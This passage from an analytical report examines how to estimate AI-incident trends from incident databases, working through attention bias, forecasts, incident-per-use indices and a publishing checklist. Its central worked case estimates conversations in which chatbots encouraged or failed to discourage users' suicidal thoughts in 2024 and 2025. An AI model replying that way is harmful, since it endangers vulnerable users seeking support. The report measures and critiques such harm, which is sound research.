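Adjusting for attention assumes that attention affects how many incidents people report and that harm doesn't affect attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that deepfake scams double from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, a database records 1% of them, and news about the new scams doubles searches. The database's count rises from 10 to 20. Now suppose that scams stay at 1,000 a month, but a film about deepfakes doubles searches, and reporters look harder and find 2% of the scams. The count and the search data are the same as in the first case, so an adjustment that removes the rise would do so in both cases, though it is correct only in the second.

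Real data mix changes in harm with changes in attention. Abraham and colleagues mention the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, which caused a spike in worldwide attention. The harm came first, so removing the effect of that attention would also remove part of the harm from the data. They acknowledge that no adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes from people's increased vigilance.

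Dividing by the volume of AI news has a similar problem. According to the OECD, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall in a month full of stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if AI caused as much harm as before.

Timing can help a little, because searches that rise before a batch of incidents are more likely to have caused extra reporting than searches that rise afterwards. A source that doesn't depend on journalists helps more. For example, investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues, although only some of those cases involved deepfakes. Without such a source, an analyst should publish the trend with and without the adjustment and treat the gap between them as uncertainty.

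### Harmful chatbot replies in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues applied their whole method to chatbots and self-harm. They tried to estimate the number of conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. No direct count exists, so they combined several published figures.

| Quantity | Figure used | Main assumption |
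|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, about 850 million in December 2025 | Growth followed a straight line between the published figures |
| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million, rising to 243 million | 18% of users are in the US, and web traffic shows each chatbot's share of users |
| Users with such a conversation in a given week | 0.15% | OpenAI's figure from October 2025 holds for every chatbot and both years |
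| Conversations with a harmful reply | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's test results for its default models hold for every chatbot |

Multiplying the second and third rows and adding up the weeks gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Applying the last row gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. The researchers call a trend "mitigating" when exposure grows and harm per unit of exposure shrinks, even if total harm rises, as it did here.

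They judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then repeatedly drew random values for the four quantities within those margins and classified each draw. In the published result, 58.6% of draws were mitigating, 9.8% were escalating (both exposure and harm per conversation rose) and 31.6% were unclassifiable.

With these inputs, about 82% of draws came out as mitigating and 14% as escalating. The method reports 58.6% for mitigating because it reduces the classifiable total to about 69%, which is the share of draws in which harm per conversation fell minus the share in which it rose, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". This is cautious, but a reader could easily mistake the 58.6% for a probability.

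The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of harmful replies. An error in the number of users affects both equally and cancels when you divide one by the other. Harm per conversation is the share of harmful replies, which fell from 60% to about 33%. If the simulation passed each exposure error to harm and kept the same overall margins, the weight for "mitigating" would rise from 58.6% to about 80%.

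The result therefore depends on OpenAI's test figures, and they have several weaknesses:

- OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones.
- It published no figures for models before GPT-4o, so the estimate for early 2024 is an extrapolation.
- Models can behave worse in long conversations, and users can choose a model other than the default.
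- Other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same time. Mengesha and colleagues note that ChatGPT's share of users fell over the period, which makes this assumption matter more.

Bounds can be used to test the last weakness. Suppose ChatGPT had 75% of the conversations in 2024 and 65% in 2025, and the share of harmful replies from other chatbots stayed constant. If none of the other chatbots' replies were harmful, the overall harmful share fell from 45% to 22%. If all of them were, it fell from 70% to 57%. The overall share also fell at every constant level in between, so the decline could disappear only if the other chatbots got much worse.

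The yearly totals also hide a reversal. The researchers' inputs imply about 133,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, roughly 600,000 in July 2025 and 126,000 in December 2025. On these figures, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024 but had fallen to about its January 2024 level by December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier treats a spike and its reversal as steady change. Quarterly periods would have shown the reversal here.

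### Forecasts and indices built on raw counts

Many published trends use counts without any of these corrections. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* presents the AIID's rise beside the OECD's monthly counts, which reached 435 at the start of 2026, and describes the two patterns as similar. Both sources depend on news coverage, so their agreement is weak evidence that harm is rising.

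One forecast trained on the AIID's yearly counts projects 6 to 11 times as many incidents in 2030 as in 2025. Its model has the expected count growing at a constant yearly rate, with a higher rate after 2021, and the projected range implies growth of 43% to 62% a year from 2025. The forecasters state that they are predicting recorded incidents. If the share of incidents that get recorded also grew by 10% a year, real incidents in 2030 would be only 3.7 to 6.8 times the 2025 number. Testing the forecast against past AIID counts can't detect this, because those counts contain the same changes in reporting.

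The forecast also assumes that the database's editors can keep up with new reports. Reaching six to 11 times the 2025 total would require about 180 to 330 new records a month, but the AIID added about 49 a month between May and July 2026, according to Atherton. The forecasters note that one person compiled half of the reports. A 2030 total below the forecast could mean that AI had become safer or that the editors lacked the time to add more records.

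In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) divide incidents by use and reach a more reassuring conclusion. Their incident index averages AIID records, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts. Their usage index averages numbers of users, messages, computing volume and business spending, with spending counted twice. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew by a factor of 3.77 and the usage index by a factor of 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell to 19.6% of their starting level.

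Trout and colleagues list biases that push in opposite directions. Media attention inflates the AIID's count, but failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and they suspect that this under-reporting is the larger effect. Companies that invest in detection find more violations, and their disclosures include harm that they prevented. Models that reason at length before answering use far more computing per question, which inflates the usage figure in the denominator.

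Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each data series, then without each pair of series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. No single series therefore drives the decline, but this test can't detect a bias that several series share. For the true rate to have stayed constant, the combined reporting share would have had to drop to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That is a large drop, though reporting of severe allergic reactions differed almost sixfold between two flu vaccines. The one comparison within a single company gives a much smaller decline. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and its users' messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio fell about 12%.

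### A checklist for publishing an estimate

A reader can check an estimate only if the analyst publishes the choices behind it. The right-hand column lists when it is better to withhold a number.

| Item | What to publish | Withhold the number if |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The harm, place, period, least serious event that counts, and whether the unit is incidents, people or conversations | The records don't show which events belong |
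| Dates | The kind of date used, how many records have a substitute date, and the date of the database copy | The question is when harm occurred and most records have only a press date |
| Lists | Each list's rules, and any sources or contributors it shares with another | Every list depends on the press and the harm rarely gets coverage |
| Matching error | Rates of false and missed matches from an audit, and their effect on the total | Nobody has audited the links |
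| Delay test | The cutoff, the errors in past nowcasts, and how often the intervals contained the later count | Delays have just changed and no plausible range is available |
| Dependence range | The total at several odds ratios between the lists, with a reason for each end of the range | No range can be justified |
| Exposure | The denominator's source, and whether it covers the same places, dates and systems as the incidents | The denominator's growth is a guess |
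| Trend | The assumed range for the change in reporting share, and the resulting range of growth | The range includes both a rise and a fall (publish the range, but claim no direction) |

The delay test needs the full time from an incident to its entry in the database. The AI Incident Database's "Reporting Lag" page measures only the time from the incident to the publication of its first report.

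Mengesha and colleagues also withhold trends when the data are too weak. Their software reports no trend from a database if either period has fewer than three matching records, a rule that would have excluded the AIID's two self-harm records for 2024. They declined to classify three of their other cases. In one industry source, data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably came from a change in which organisations contributed data, and nobody counts failed attacks. Complaints about deepfake investment scams rose by half, but the researchers could only guess whether attempted scams had risen faster.

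Their other case was wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two a year from 2022 to 2024. The only search totals the researchers could find covered seven federal agencies, which ran about 60,000 searches in roughly five years. State and local police make most such searches, and nobody keeps a full inventory of them. The researchers published no rate, but a full inventory would make one possible.
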